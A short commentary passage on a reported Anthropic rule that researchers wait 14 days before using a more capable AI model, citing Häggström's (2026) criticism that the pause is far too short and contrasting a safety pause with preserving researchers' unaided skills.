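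In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short for that purpose. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The wait fits the definition of holding back only superficially. Anthropic's researchers decline to consult a more capable AI for two weeks, but their purpose is to slow down AI development. The announced rule does not stop them from using the previous model, so they would get no more unaided practice than in any other two weeks. A safety wait works if it gives people time to find a danger before the new model speeds up research, even if nobody learns anything about doing that research themselves. A company that also wanted to preserve its researchers' skills would have to give them some work to do without any AI model.
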